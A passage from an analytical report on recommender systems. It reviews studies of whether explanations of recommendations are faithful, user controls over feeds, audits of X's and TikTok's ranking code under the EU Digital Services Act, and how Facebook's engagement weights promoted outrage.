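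The study was small, and it used reading about a book as a substitute for reading the book itself. The average gap between the two ratings can also mislead. If one person expects a 5 and settles on a 3, and another expects a 1 and settles on a 3, the average gap is zero although both were wrong by two points. A good explanation needs to bring each person's two ratings close together.

### Plausible reasons for a black box's choices

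Shmaryahu, Shani and Shapira (2020), in *Post-hoc Explanations for Complex Model Recommendations using Simple Methods*, tested explanations that were not designed to reflect how the models worked. Two black-box models, matrix factorisation and a variational autoencoder, recommended films. Six simple recommenders then scored the same films, and if one of them also scored a film highly, the reason for its score could be used as the explanation. A user might read that the system had recommended a film because it shared an actor with one they liked, although neither black-box model had any information about actors.

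The 207 participants, mostly engineering students, rated films with and without explanations, and later rated the explanations themselves. The table gives average ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5, for five of the six reasons and for an empty default, which said only that the system predicted a good match. The last column covers films that a reason fitted but that participants rated without seeing that reason. For the default, it covers films that no reason fitted.

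| Reason | The explanation | Films shown with it | Films rated without seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who like a film you watched also like this one | 3.83 | 4.04 | 4.27 |
| Shares actors, genre or director with a film you liked | 3.74 | 4.41 | 4.40 |
| Has a similar description to a film you liked | 3.73 | 4.25 | 4.63 |
| Empty default | 3.66 | 3.11 | 3.55 |
| People who like the same films as you like it | 3.59 | 4.04 | 4.62 |
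| Has actors, genres or directors you often like | 3.32 | 4.75 | 4.73 |

The default explanation, a sentence with no content, scored 3.66, only 0.17 less than the best explanation and more than two that gave personal reasons. The sixth explanation, that the film was popular, scored lowest at 3.26. Participants rated different explanations on different films, so small gaps mean little, but this method is a poor way to detect a good explanation if an empty sentence can score so well.

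Films shown with the shared-actor reason had an average rating of 4.41, compared with 3.69 for all films without an explanation. But films that the same reason fitted averaged 4.40 when participants did not see it, so the reason probably applied to films that people would have liked anyway, a possibility that Shmaryahu and colleagues acknowledge. For most of the other reasons, ratings were lower when people saw the explanation, although some of these averages come from very few films (the 4.75 in the last row comes from four).

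Many participants didn't look for a reason. They opened the explanation for 24% of recommendations when it was behind a button, and opened the rest of it for only 14% when they could already see its first few words.

In a questionnaire afterwards, participants said an explanation should be easy to understand, accurate, convincing and short. The only property they did not consider important was a full account of how the system works. Shmaryahu and colleagues take this as support for simple explanations that leave out the real mechanism. However, no participant saw an explanation of the real mechanism, so they had to imagine one to compare with the explanations they had read. A user can also want accuracy without wanting a full account. Someone may have no interest in matrix factorisation and still object to being told that an actor was the reason for a recommendation when the system had no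 data about actors.

### Explanations written from a readable model

Manderlier, Lecron and colleagues (2025), in *From latent factors to language*, came closer to comparing faithful explanations with unfaithful ones. They used a form of matrix factorisation whose numbers have a direct meaning. The model learns a few "user types", each with a predicted rating from 1 to 5 for every film, and represents each real user as a mixture of types. If a hypothetical user is 60% type 1 and 40% type 2, and the predicted ratings for a film are 5 for type 1 and 3 for type 2, the user's predicted rating is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.2.

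The study's model had five types and 100 films. A language model wrote a description of each type from its predicted ratings. The "Thought Provoker" liked dark, psychological films such as *Parasite* and *Fight Club*, while the "Dark Explorer" liked intense, unconventional ones such as *Joker* and *Pulp Fiction*. The descriptions overlap even with only five types, and they are a language model's summary of numbers that the recommender uses directly.

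At a French-speaking university in Belgium, 440 students and staff each rated ten films, and 326 of them later judged three recommendations each. One group saw only a synopsis. The other three also saw an explanation that the language model wrote from the user types, from films the participant had rated highly, or from both.

People who read the history-based explanations agreed more strongly than those who read the model-based ones that the text showed why the system had recommended the film and helped them understand, in broad terms, how the system worked. The model does not compare a new film directly with the films a user liked, so the history-based explanations made people feel they understood the system better while giving them a less accurate picture of it. The differences were barely statistically significant (p = 0.037 and p = 0.044), and the effects were small at most.

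Participants were less satisfied with explanations that combined both sources than with either of the other two types, and some could not see how the films in the combined explanations were connected. Film ratings did not differ significantly among the four groups, including the one without explanations.

Participants' apparent preference for a familiar falsehood over the truth is hard to interpret because the experiment did not offer them the truth in a usable form. Manderlier and colleagues instructed the language model not to mention matrix factorisation or the weights of the user types, and to write something that would arouse curiosity. One model-based explanation said that *Forrest Gump* might appeal because it "blends an epic and emotional story". Participants complained that such texts could apply to any film or user. Although the language model had received faithful information,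 readers learned almost nothing about the calculation from its texts. A better test would have included explanations such as "you are 60% like viewers who enjoy dark psychological films, and we predict that they would give this one 4.6".

The history-based explanations may not have been entirely false either. A user's mixture of types comes from their ten ratings, so removing a film they had rated could change the recommendation. But the language model chose which films to mention by their resemblance to the new one, and Manderlier and colleagues did not remove those films and refit the recommender to test whether they had affected the recommendation.

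The gap between feeling informed and being informed also appears outside this experiment. Manderlier and colleagues cite a review of 97 user studies of AI explanations, which found that explanations generally improve people's sense of understanding but have inconsistent effects on trust.

### TikTok's reasons for showing a video

TikTok tells users why it recommended particular videos. Outsiders can check these reasons against what an account has done, although they can't test them by deleting part of the history and rerunning the model. Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024) did this check in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, using automated accounts whose behaviour they controlled. The accounts collected a large set of recommended videos and saved TikTok's explanations where available. The researchers compared these explanations with each account's behaviour and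 with the information attached to each video.

Some generic reasons, such as "This video is popular in your country", appeared in every explanation. Such a reason may be true, but it applies equally to everyone in the country, so it cannot explain why one user there received the video and another did not.

Many of the reasons TikTok gave did not match what the accounts had done. One account had never commented on anything, yet TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as a reason for 34% of the videos it recommended to that account.

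This check catches only explanations that refer to events that never happened. If an account had commented on cooking videos, the same sentence could be true but still unfaithful, because those comments might not have influenced the recommendation. The real rate of unfaithful explanations could therefore be much higher than the rate of contradictions.

The audit also can't show where the error arose. TikTok might generate its explanations separately from the ranker, or a label meant for several kinds of interaction might have the wrong wording. TikTok could easily detect the error in either case, because it has a record of every comment and could check the explanation against that record before showing it. Ordinary users are much less likely to notice, since someone who comments now and then would probably accept the explanation without trying to remember which videos they had commented on.

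TikTok may have since fixed the fault, and Mosnar and colleagues found that results of one-off TikTok audits often hold only briefly. But a false explanation can stay in use as long as nobody compares it with the record, and user ratings are unlikely to expose it.

Alam, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the "Why"*, gave 120 participants written scenarios containing the kinds of explanation used by Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X, and asked them to rate how clear, useful for taking action, trustworthy and satisfying the explanations were. Participants were generally satisfied, but many doubted that the platforms fully disclose how their algorithms work. People who knew more about algorithms gave higher ratings, and this knowledge mattered more than the platform or the style of explanation.

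Alam and colleagues conclude that better interface design is not enough, because users need some knowledge of algorithms to interpret an explanation. That may be right, but high ratings from knowledgeable people do not show that they interpreted the explanations correctly. They may have filled gaps in the explanations with what they already knew. The scenarios also gave participants no way to compare a stated reason with their own history, the comparison Mousavi and colleagues used to find the false comments.

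### Telling a feed what to show

Controls allow a more practical test, because users can see whether a feed does what they asked. Bell (2026) reported in *Don't like your Facebook feed?* that Meta began asking Facebook users in October 2026 what they would like to see instead of their current feed. In *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, Hutchinson (2026) describes a chatbot prompt that lets people add or remove interests.

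This resembles the editable text profile that Radlinski and colleagues proposed, but in their design the recommender uses only the text. Meta combines the user's instructions with its existing signals, according to Trattner (2026) in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* lists how a person has engaged with similar content among those signals, which models use to predict which posts the person will value. The written request is therefore one influence among many, and a user can't tell from the prompt how much it counts.

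Trattner, who studies news recommenders, gives the example of someone who spends two weeks reading about an illness while a friend waits for test results. The results are reassuring, but the feed may keep showing articles about the illness. Meta says that a written instruction can change recommendations within the same session. But if the person asks to see no more about the illness and later watches one video about it, the system could treat the viewing as a change of mind or keep following the instruction, and the user needs to know which it does.

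Trattner wants controls to distinguish showing less of a topic, pausing it for a month and excluding it until further notice. A pause should last for the stated time even if the person reads a related article. Other Meta controls show why the duration needs to be clear. On Threads, Meta's text-based network, a request posted to the algorithm expires after three days, according to PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*. That suits someone following a sports final better than someone trying to avoid gambling, but at least the limit is definite. Instagram's reset button clears the recommendations, but the system then starts learning from behaviour again, so an unwanted interest could return.

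Instagram also shows people a list of their inferred interests. Language models make such lists possible by describing clusters of similar content in ordinary words. A sensible name for a topic doesn't guarantee control over it, and the same is true of labels for a sparse autoencoder's features. If a person removes "fitness" and the same videos return under "healthy eating", the list may have described their tastes well without giving them an effective way to change their feed.

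### MySky's sliders

MySky, a feed for Bluesky, goes further by letting users set the numbers themselves. Bluesky is a social network whose open technology lets outsiders build feeds. Jonathan Stray, who led the ranking experiment on Facebook, Reddit and X, created MySky with the researcher Renée DiResta. In September 2026, DiResta and Kramer reported in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* that it had more than 60,000 daily users.

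A settings panel covers the three usual stages of a recommender:

- **Sources.** Users decide how much of the candidate pool comes from people they follow, posts those people liked, authors and topics they have liked before, and posts popular across the network. One set of values in the published screenshots is 30%, 20%, 25% and 25%. Raising one share lowers the others. A separate slider sets how far back the feed looks, from a few hours to a week.
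- **Ranking.** Each post receives one score for how likely the user is to like, share or comment on it, and another for how constructive it is. Users set the weight of each, and a further slider covers politics.
- **Diversification.** Penalties for repeated authors and repeated topics keep either from taking over the feed.

Changing the ranking weights can reorder posts even if their scores stay the same, as it can in Instagram's value model, but Meta doesn't publish its weights or let users set them.

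DiResta and Kramer describe the panel as showing the whole pipeline "exactly as it runs". This is fair for the stages and settings, but not for the scores. A model trained on past behaviour has to predict the chance that a user will like a post, and judging a post's constructiveness at this scale also requires a trained model. A user can see that constructiveness has a weight of 0.5, but not why a sarcastic post got a low score or whether the model treats all political opinions alike. The topic settings have a similar limit, because the system first has to decide which posts are about the same topic.

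The readable part is still useful. Someone who sees too many posts by strangers can raise the share from people they follow and should be able to predict the effect without understanding any model. Someone who finds the "constructive" posts bland can lower that weight, but can't correct how the model measures constructiveness.

MySky's 60,000 users chose to try an adjustable feed, so they may be unusually willing to use its controls. The number of daily users also doesn't show how many open the panel or get what they want from it. Participants ignored most of the hidden film explanations, which suggests that many people on a large platform would never move a slider and that the default weights would matter more to them than being able to change the settings.

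### What to measure instead of satisfaction

People can be satisfied with an explanation because it is familiar, short or well written, so their satisfaction does not show that it is true. Asking them to predict what the recommender will do is a better test of whether they have understood it.

In the toy version of EASE, user c's score for film 2 came entirely from film 1. One group of users could read the true explanation, "because you watched film 1", and another the false one, "because you watched film 3". Both groups would then predict how the score would change if user c deleted film 3. The first group should expect little change, which is correct, and the second should expect the score to fall. The two groups might rate their explanations equally highly, even though only the first would have learned something true about the model.

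Whether users can correct their recommendations is a harder test and closer to what they want. Researchers could ask people to reduce sports-betting videos without losing football, then record how much of each topic remains, how many attempts the change took and whether it lasted. Trattner proposes similar checks, including whether an excluded topic returns early and whether "show less" reduces a topic compared with a suitable baseline. The baseline matters because betting videos might become rarer for everyone once a tournament ends.

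A faithful explanation may still not help a user change a recommendation. Barkan and colleagues found that a recommended film often stayed in the top five after they deleted the four films in the user's history that mattered most to it. A user who acted on that explanation would see no change and might reasonably conclude that the explanation was wrong. The service would need to tell the user that many other films supported the same recommendation, or offer a control that affects all of them at once.

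To measure whether explanations help users choose better, researchers could extend Bilgic and Mooney's design by having people watch the film before giving the second rating. The films should include poor matches, because otherwise explanations that praise every film would look accurate. Fidelity may matter least for helping users choose, since a synopsis and two honest reviews might prepare someone for a film better than a perfect account of why the model chose it.

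Information about a system's reasoning can measurably help people decide whether to accept its answer. In the fraud-detection study by Bogani and colleagues, people who saw the model's concepts were right more often when the model was wrong. A comparable experiment with recommendations would give one group faithful reasons, another group plausible reasons of the same length and style, and a third group only a description of the item. If faithful reasons improved users' predictions and corrections but not their choices, a service could show the description by default and give the faithful reason only to people who ask why an item appeared or want to stop seeing others like it.

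## What can an auditor check when the internals are readable?

Behavioural audits can show that a feed sends someone too many betting videos, but they rarely show which part of the system is responsible. An auditor who can look inside the system should be better able to find that part. Companies can grant several kinds of access, but most are useful even if nobody can read the model.

### Five kinds of access

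Suppose an auditor suspects a video service of favouring films from its own studio (self-preferencing). The service could give the auditor any of five things.

- **Code** contains any explicit rule, such as one that moves the studio's films up the list. It does not contain preferences that the model has learned from data, and it may not show which optional rules are switched on.
- **Engagement weights** show what the service rewards. If viewers save the studio's films unusually often, a large weight on saves favours those films even though no rule mentions the studio.
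- **Trained parameters** let the auditor run the model on invented users and compare its scores for the studio's films with its scores for similar ones.
- **Data** on what users saw and did show how often the service displayed its own films, and to whom.
- **The ability to rerun the system** lets the auditor change one setting and see the whole list that a particular user would have received.

Training data can affect a model's behavior more than its code does. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, two models trained on the same data with different algorithms generally behave much more alike than two models trained on different data with the same algorithm.

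None of the five requires a readable model. Readability helps with a further question, which is why the model scores the studio's films higher.

### What X has published

In 2023 Twitter, now X, published much of the code behind its "For You" feed. According to the newsletter *X just open sourced its algorithm*, the system had hundreds of hand-engineered features, which are inputs that engineers design, such as a count of how often one user has replied to another. Twitter also published the weights it gave to different kinds of engagement. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reports that a retweet counted twice as much as a like and a reply 27 times as much. Twitter did not publish key parameters, sets of features or the data.

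On 20 January 2026, X published a different system. It is built around Phoenix, a transformer adapted from Grok-1, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Phoenix uses a user's recent actions to predict how they will respond to each post. X (2026) states in the repository's introduction that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics from the system".

This made the published code less useful to auditors. With the older system, they could ask why the model needed a particular input. In Phoenix, a preference for some kind of post exists only in the learned parameters, and X did not publish the live model's parameters. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* points out that information about the training data was also missing.

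The sentence about hand-engineered features describes how the model judges relevance, but it is easy to misread as a claim about the whole feed. On 13 August 2026 X published a much larger version of the code, 10 to 15 times the earlier size according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Slashdot. This version contains many hand-set rules, and *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) describes several of them. X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75 and lowers the score of each further post by the same author. It also lifts some recent posts by authors with few followers towards the 15th or 16th place. SimClusters, a component of the 2023 system, still helps to find candidate posts.

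The earlier 2026 releases appear to have left out a good deal of code. In May the repository contained only Rust and Python, but Pensler reports in *Auf GitHub* that about 24% of the August code was in Scala, the main language of the older system.

The August release also included working engagement weights. Likes and reposts had the same weights as in 2023, 0.5 and 1, while the weight on replies had fallen from 27 to 5. Copying a post's link had a weight of 20, and reporting a post had a weight of −234. Each weight is multiplied by the predicted chance of that action, as in Instagram's value model, so one report does not cancel 468 likes. X's developers explain that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If a post has a 2% chance of a like, that chance adds 0.01 to its score, and a chance of a report a thousandth as large subtracts less than 0.005. An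 auditor cannot work out these chances for any real post without the live model.

*What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the repository, lists what X withheld in August. The table sorts the published and missing material by kind of access.

| Access | Published | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Retrieval, ranking, filtering and training | Ads auction, live retrieval server, some rule files, prompts for the content checker |
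| Weights | Working engagement weights and many hand-set limits | Several severity cut-offs, replaced by 9.99 |
| Trained parameters | A small demonstration model, released in May | The live model |
| Data | Synthetic examples | Training data, real users' histories and the network of who follows whom |
| Rerunning | Small models, from retrieval to ranking | Any real user's feed |

Social Media Today quotes X as saying it wants people to be able to find out for themselves whether the platform limits their reach, whether the system is fair and why they see particular content. The release helps most with reach. A tool called "Under the Hood" lets a trial group download a summary of labels X applied to their accounts and posts in the past month that may have limited their visibility. An auditor would have to compare how the live system treats different groups to judge fairness, and would need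 the live model and a person's history to explain why that person saw a particular post.

Outsiders also have to trust that X runs the code it publishes. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that Musk promised in July to invite third parties to check this. Auditors need to follow up on such promises. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* records an earlier commitment to monthly updates, but a copy of the repository made after the May release has only three sets of changes in its history.

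Researchers could test part of the published code without X's help, using feeds donated by volunteers. If the boost for small authors is active, qualifying posts should appear around the 15th and 16th places unusually often. A match would support X's description of its system but not prove it, because different code might produce the same pattern.

### FunnelAudit and the replay of one recommendation

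An auditor with complete access still has to deal with overlapping parts. If two retrieval routes find the same film, switching off only one changes nothing, just as deleting a single film left LIA's OR rule true. *FunnelAudit* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for such cases.

1. **Register the incident.** The reviewers name a user, an item and the outcome to explain, for example that a film was missing from the user's top ten.
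2. **Register the controls.** They list the settings under review, who is responsible for each, and one permitted alternative, such as switching a retrieval route off. They also specify which later stages must run again.
3. **Replay every combination.** Nine on–off controls give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. For each, the system rebuilds the candidate list, reruns the ranker and records whether the film appears.
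4. **Find the smallest decisive change.** For a control c, the program looks for the smallest set W of other changes that leaves the outcome as it was, but reverses it once c changes too. The control's degree of responsibility is 1 / (1 + the size of W). If changing c alone is enough, W is empty and the degree is 1.
5. **Issue a certificate.** This records W and the two replays, with and without the change to c, so that someone else can repeat them. If no such W exists, the complete table of outcomes serves as the evidence.

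In Li and colleagues' example, nine routes each suggest up to 200 films. A fusion step gives each film points for its position in each route's list and keeps the 200 films with the most points. SASRec, a neural network, then picks ten. For one user, seven routes found *Mary Poppins*, but SASRec ranked it 15th. The reviewers ask about a route that had not found the film. Switching off that route alone leaves *Mary Poppins* in 15th place. Switching off three other routes instead also leaves it outside the top ten. If the reviewers then switch off the route in question too, competing films lose the points it gave them, *Mary Poppins* gets through the fusion step, and SASRec ranks it sixth. The route's degree of responsibility is therefore 1/4.

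Li and colleagues applied this to 258,809 user-item pairs from film, beauty and retail data, using three ways of combining the routes. At least one control was responsible in 4.24% to 16.24% of incidents, depending on the data and the design. Switching off one control at a time found only 0.36% to 7.45% of the pairs of an incident and a responsible control. Trying 128 random sets of other changes for each pair found 71% to 94%.

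The very low recovery rate is partly due to how responsibility is defined. The average degree was between 0.15 and 0.27, so a typical responsible control mattered only after several others had changed. An engineer who wants *Mary Poppins* to appear learns little from knowing that one route would matter if three others were off. The one-at-a-time test correctly shows whether a single change would have been enough, but it can't rule out that a control played some part.

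The procedure also explains recommended items much better than missing ones. Every recommended item has at least one responsible control, because the item must disappear at some point as the routes are switched off. Only 2.44% to 10.20% of missing items had a responsible control. The rest stayed out of the top ten in every permitted combination, so a creator who asked why the system had not recommended their video would usually learn only that the registered controls were not responsible. The reason might lie in SASRec, which the audit reran but did not examine.

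The three designs differed on whether an item made the top ten in at most 2.39% of incidents. But for items missing under both designs being compared, the sets of responsible routes differed by 21% to 54%, measured as one minus the Jaccard index. An auditor who works on a simplified copy of a system, such as X's demonstration model, could therefore blame the wrong component even if the copy recommends almost the same posts.

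With FunnelAudit, an auditor can check a system without being able to interpret its ranking model, which was SASRec in these audits. The auditor does need the trained parameters, the user's history and the ability to rerun every affected stage. A separately written program reproduced all 9,121,792 outcomes that Li and colleagues checked. But their pipeline was a reconstruction with at most ten controls. Thirty controls would give more than a billion combinations, and Instagram's Explore has hundreds of adjustable settings.

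### Reachability, stability and access to gradients

FunnelAudit explains a recommendation that has already happened. Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, measure how much power people have over what they will see. *Reachability* is the highest probability of receiving item j that a user could bring about by choosing their ratings:

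reachability = max over f of P( item j at step t + k | the user rates by strategy f )

The strategy f assigns a rating to each item the user is shown over k steps. In the forward-looking version, the system responds to each rating by choosing what to show next. The backward-looking version keeps the items the user actually saw, changes their ratings and updates the model.

*Stability* is how little a user's recommendations change in response to other people's ratings. To measure it, the auditor looks for the ratings by one other user that would change the recommendations most. If even those ratings have little effect, the user's feed is stable. An online seller who games the system with duplicate listings, for example, exploits low stability.

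The backward-looking measure can help decide who is responsible for a narrow feed. If someone who sees only cat videos would have had a varied feed had they rated some of them badly, Sharma and colleagues would not count the narrow feed as a loss of agency. This standard is generous to the platform, since the user may not have known that lower ratings would make the feed more varied.

To find either maximum, the auditor has to search through possible ratings. A gradient shows how the probability changes with a tiny change in each rating, and therefore which way to adjust them all. An auditor who can only query the system can estimate it by moving the strategy's settings θ slightly in a random direction z and then in the opposite direction:

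slope along z ≈ [ P(θ + εz) − P(θ − εz) ] / 2ε

On film ratings, the search with true gradients raised reachability more than the search with estimated gradients, though both raised it. For stability, the two searches gave the same answer. Sharma and colleagues prove that, in matrix factorisation, extreme ratings cause the greatest disruption if the users' embeddings stay fixed. An auditor without gradients could therefore just test extreme ratings in that case.

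If a poor search misses the best strategy for reaching an item, users seem to have less control than they do, which makes the platform look worse. If it misses the most disruptive ratings, the system looks safer from manipulation than it is.

To compute exact gradients, an auditor needs the trained parameters but does not have to understand them. With EASE, an auditor can find a film's highest possible score without a search, because the history that produces it contains every film with a positive weight towards that film.

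Matrix factorisation gave users more reachability than a recurrent neural network did, but less stability. Auditors should be careful with the measure used here because it divides the final probability by the original one. Some probabilities rose a thousandfold when recommendations were less random, but a thousandfold rise from one in a million only reaches one in a thousand. Sharma and colleagues also link less randomness to larger gains in reachability in their results, but state the opposite in their conclusion.

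### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act creates several rights to examine how recommenders work. Article 27 requires online platforms to state the main parameters of their recommenders in their terms and conditions, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance, but it does not require numerical weights.

Under Article 37, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also pay for an independent audit at least once a year and give the auditors access to all relevant data and premises. Under Article 40, regulators can demand the data they need to check compliance and ask a platform to explain "the design, the logic, the functioning and the testing" of its recommenders. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can request data to study systemic risks, but a platform may ask for changes to a request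 that would expose trade secrets.

None of these duties requires an interpretable model. The duty to explain a recommender's logic comes closest, but a platform could describe the objective, inputs and tests of a black box without knowing what any of its parameters means. Article 38 does affect design, since it obliges the largest platforms to offer a feed not based on profiling, but that feed could still come from an unreadable model.

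Recent enforcement has focused on effects. On 6 November 2026, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the European Commission objected to "rabbit holes", in which users who interact with videos about sadness, isolation or body image are shown more of them. Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that Article 34 requires platforms to assess how their recommenders may create or aggravate such risks, and that Article 35 requires effective measures to reduce them. The Commission considers that TikTok did neither adequately.

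The Commission had already objected in February to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay and highly personalised recommendations, and in July it made preliminary findings about the protection of minors. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, reports that the February case could lead to a fine of up to 6% of the global turnover of TikTok's parent company, ByteDance. TikTok called those findings "categorically false". Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) counts the November finding as the fifth against TikTok and notes that none has yet had far-reaching consequences.

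The Commission did not need a readable model to bring the rabbit-hole case, because anyone with a test account can look for the pattern it starts from. TikTok may need to know more to comply, because assessing how a recommender's functioning creates a risk involves finding causes. It could look for them by experiment, for example by lowering the weight on watch time for some users and counting the videos about sadness they receive. Readable features might help it choose which experiments to run.

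### Questions that readable features could answer

A readable feature is most useful when an auditor already has a specific suspicion. The auditor usually needs another kind of access as well.

| Question | What a readable feature could show | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model use a sensitive trait? | That the model represents the trait, or a close substitute for it | A rerun with the feature changed |
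| Does the service favour its own products? | A feature that is active on those products and raises their scores | Scores for similar products from rivals |
| Does the service hold back certain authors? | A feature or label that lowers their posts | Records of how often it applied, and to whom |
| Do men and women see different job adverts? | A possible cause | Data on what each group saw |

The developer's blog post *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed* describes a step in X's code that guesses a user's gender, a sensitive trait, and attaches a confidence score. This shows that the software can make the guess, but not whether the guess affects the feed. An auditor with the live model could change the guess, keep everything else the same and compare the rankings. If the rankings stayed the same, Phoenix might still be inferring gender from the user's history, as the embeddings in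 the fashion study appeared to do.

Self-preferencing is hard to tell from popularity. A feature that is active on a studio's own films and raises their scores might reflect an unfair advantage or viewers' liking for the studio's style. An auditor could get a better idea by comparing the films with similar ones from rivals. Even then, viewers may have watched the studio's films because the home page promoted them, in which case the model would have accurately learned a preference from biased data.

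An auditor who can read a label's name in the code may not be able to tell how the label is used. The code Twitter released in 2023 contained labels for whether an author was a Democrat, a Republican or Elon Musk. Twitter said its engineers used the labels only to compile statistics, and CSMaP notes that the company removed such code after the release. Checking Twitter's explanation would have required access to the running system, and deleting the labels from the public copy did not show whether the company had stopped using them.

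### How a company could mislead an auditor

A company could remove a feature called "gender" and keep others that carry the same information. It could also name a feature "high production quality" when the feature responds mainly to the company's own videos. Auditors should therefore examine what activates a feature and how changing it affects the recommendations.

Rudin argues that many different models can be about equally accurate. If so, a company could also train a hundred readable models and, from those that perform equally well, choose the one whose features look most innocent, even if its recommendations favour the company as much as the others' do. An auditor could expose this by comparing what the models recommend, but only if the auditor knows that the other models exist.

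The company could also make one part of the system readable and put the preference in another. X publishes its engagement weights but not its ads auction. JOPR notes that X's system selects 50 posts and shows only 35, because visibility checks after ranking may remove some. A company could manipulate FunnelAudit's list of registered controls in the same way. In one of Li and colleagues' designs, an allocator decides how many items each route may contribute. For between 5% and 14% of the responsible routes, the smallest set of other changes included the allocator. If the company had left the allocator off the list, the audit would have missed or understated those routes' responsibility.

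The simplest way for a company to deceive an auditor is to show a model that its service does not run, or to change the model after the audit. FunnelAudit partly guards against this by requiring that a replay with every control in its original setting reproduce the recorded outcome before the audit begins. But the company usually supplies that record too, and could alter it to match the model. Users could provide an independent record by saving what appeared on their screens. An auditor could then pick some of those feeds at random, without telling the company in advance which ones, and ask it to reproduce them with the disclosed model.

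## Can interpretability reveal optimisation nobody intended?

A company can run a harmful recommender without trying to deceive anyone. Its engineers pick a target they can measure, and training finds a way to reach it that they did not foresee. This can happen in three ways:

- **Proxy failure.** The target rewards the wrong thing straight away. Outrage earns replies, so a ranker that rewards replies promotes outrage.
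- **Feedback loop.** Recommendations shape behaviour, the behaviour becomes the next training data, and the range of items a person sees gets narrower.
- **Preference shift.** Training rewards engagement over a long period, and the system earns more by changing what people like than by serving the tastes they already have.

Reading the model helps most with proxy failures, because their cause is present in every ranking. Feedback loops and preference shifts develop over many rounds of recommendation, so even a fully readable model may not reveal them.

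### Facebook's points for comments and reactions

In January 2018, Facebook began ranking its News Feed by "meaningful social interactions". Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he wanted people to interact more with friends and family, and expected them to spend less time on the site. The company also wanted to reverse a fall in comments, likes and reshares during 2017, according to internal documents described in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021). Under the new point system, a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction 5 and a significant comment 30.

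In an invented example, a photo of a friend's garden has a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment, so it scores 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50. A political insult has a 5% chance of a like, a 4% chance of an angry reaction and a 3% chance of a comment, so it scores 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.90 = 1.15. The insult scores more than twice as high because a furious comment earns as many points as a friendly one.

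The ranking change achieved much of what Facebook wanted. Comments fell more slowly, and tests in August 2018 mostly showed more people using the site each day. But many users told the company in surveys that summer that their feeds had got worse. Political parties also changed what they posted. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had led the party to go from 50% negative posts to 80%, a decision nobody could have found by reading the ranking model. About 14 months after the change, the tracking company NewsWhip found that it had pushed up articles on divisive topics such as abortion and guns, though Nieman Lab cautioned that these might have risen without it.

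Facebook had given emoji reactions, including the angry face, five times the weight of a like since 2017. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, report that an employee warned that favouring controversial posts could let in spam and clickbait, and a colleague replied that it was possible. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects to their account and presents the weights as a decision that engineers had to make about a new signal. The early warning was only a guess, but anyone who could read the weights might have made it.

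Facebook's data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxic content. They could not have learned this from the reaction's ranking weight alone. According to a 2020 document, users left 429 million angry reactions and 63 billion likes a week. Even at five points each, compared with one for a like, the angry reactions would have totalled about 2.1 billion points, or 3% of the points from likes. They mattered because they were concentrated on certain posts, and Facebook needed data on individual posts to find that out.

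Facebook cut the weight of the angry-face reaction to 4 in 2018, to 1.5 in 2020 and to zero that September. Its data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and were as active as before. The company changed other weights at the same time, so the cut to zero may not account for all of the improvement.

Publishing the weights would have helped users much earlier. Facebook said in 2017 that reactions counted only "a little more than likes". Zuckerberg encouraged people to use the angry face to show that they disliked something, although this made Facebook show them more of it.

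Another of Facebook's rules was easy to read but misleading. The company halved the scores of posts it judged to be bad. An average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few could reach a billion. A post with a score that high could still top the feed after the score was halved. Someone who read only the rule would have missed this fault, which was obvious from the scores.

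A readable feature inside the model could have shown what the weights did not. Facebook's 2010 formula had hand-set weights for types of content, such as photos. As Narayanan explains in his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the later system learned such preferences from data. The model could therefore still promote infuriating posts for the comments they would attract, even with the angry face's weight set to zero. In the invented example, the insult would still score 0.95, almost twice as much as the garden. If engineers had found a feature for outrage, of the kind that sparse autoencoders sometimes extract, they could have measured how much it raised the predicted chance of a comment. They would still have needed other evidence that the outrage did harm, because a model that predicts comments on angry posts is only making an accurate prediction.

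By 2020 Facebook knew that one cause was its ranking, which promoted posts likely to collect comments and shares as they passed along a chain of reshares. Early tests showed that weakening this effect for civic and health posts reduced false content, and Facebook made the change for those topics. Hagey and Horwitz report that Zuckerberg did not want to extend it to other topics if that would reduce engagement. A more interpretable model would not have settled this disagreement, which was about how much engagement to give up.

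Reading an optimisation target can also reveal what it leaves out. Narayanan's essay describes online adverts with pictures of earwax and toenail fungus, which succeed because a tiny share of people click on them. The advertising system ignores people who leave the page in disgust. Someone who listed everything the system rewards or penalises would notice that leaving the page was not on the list.

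### What Twitter users said they wanted

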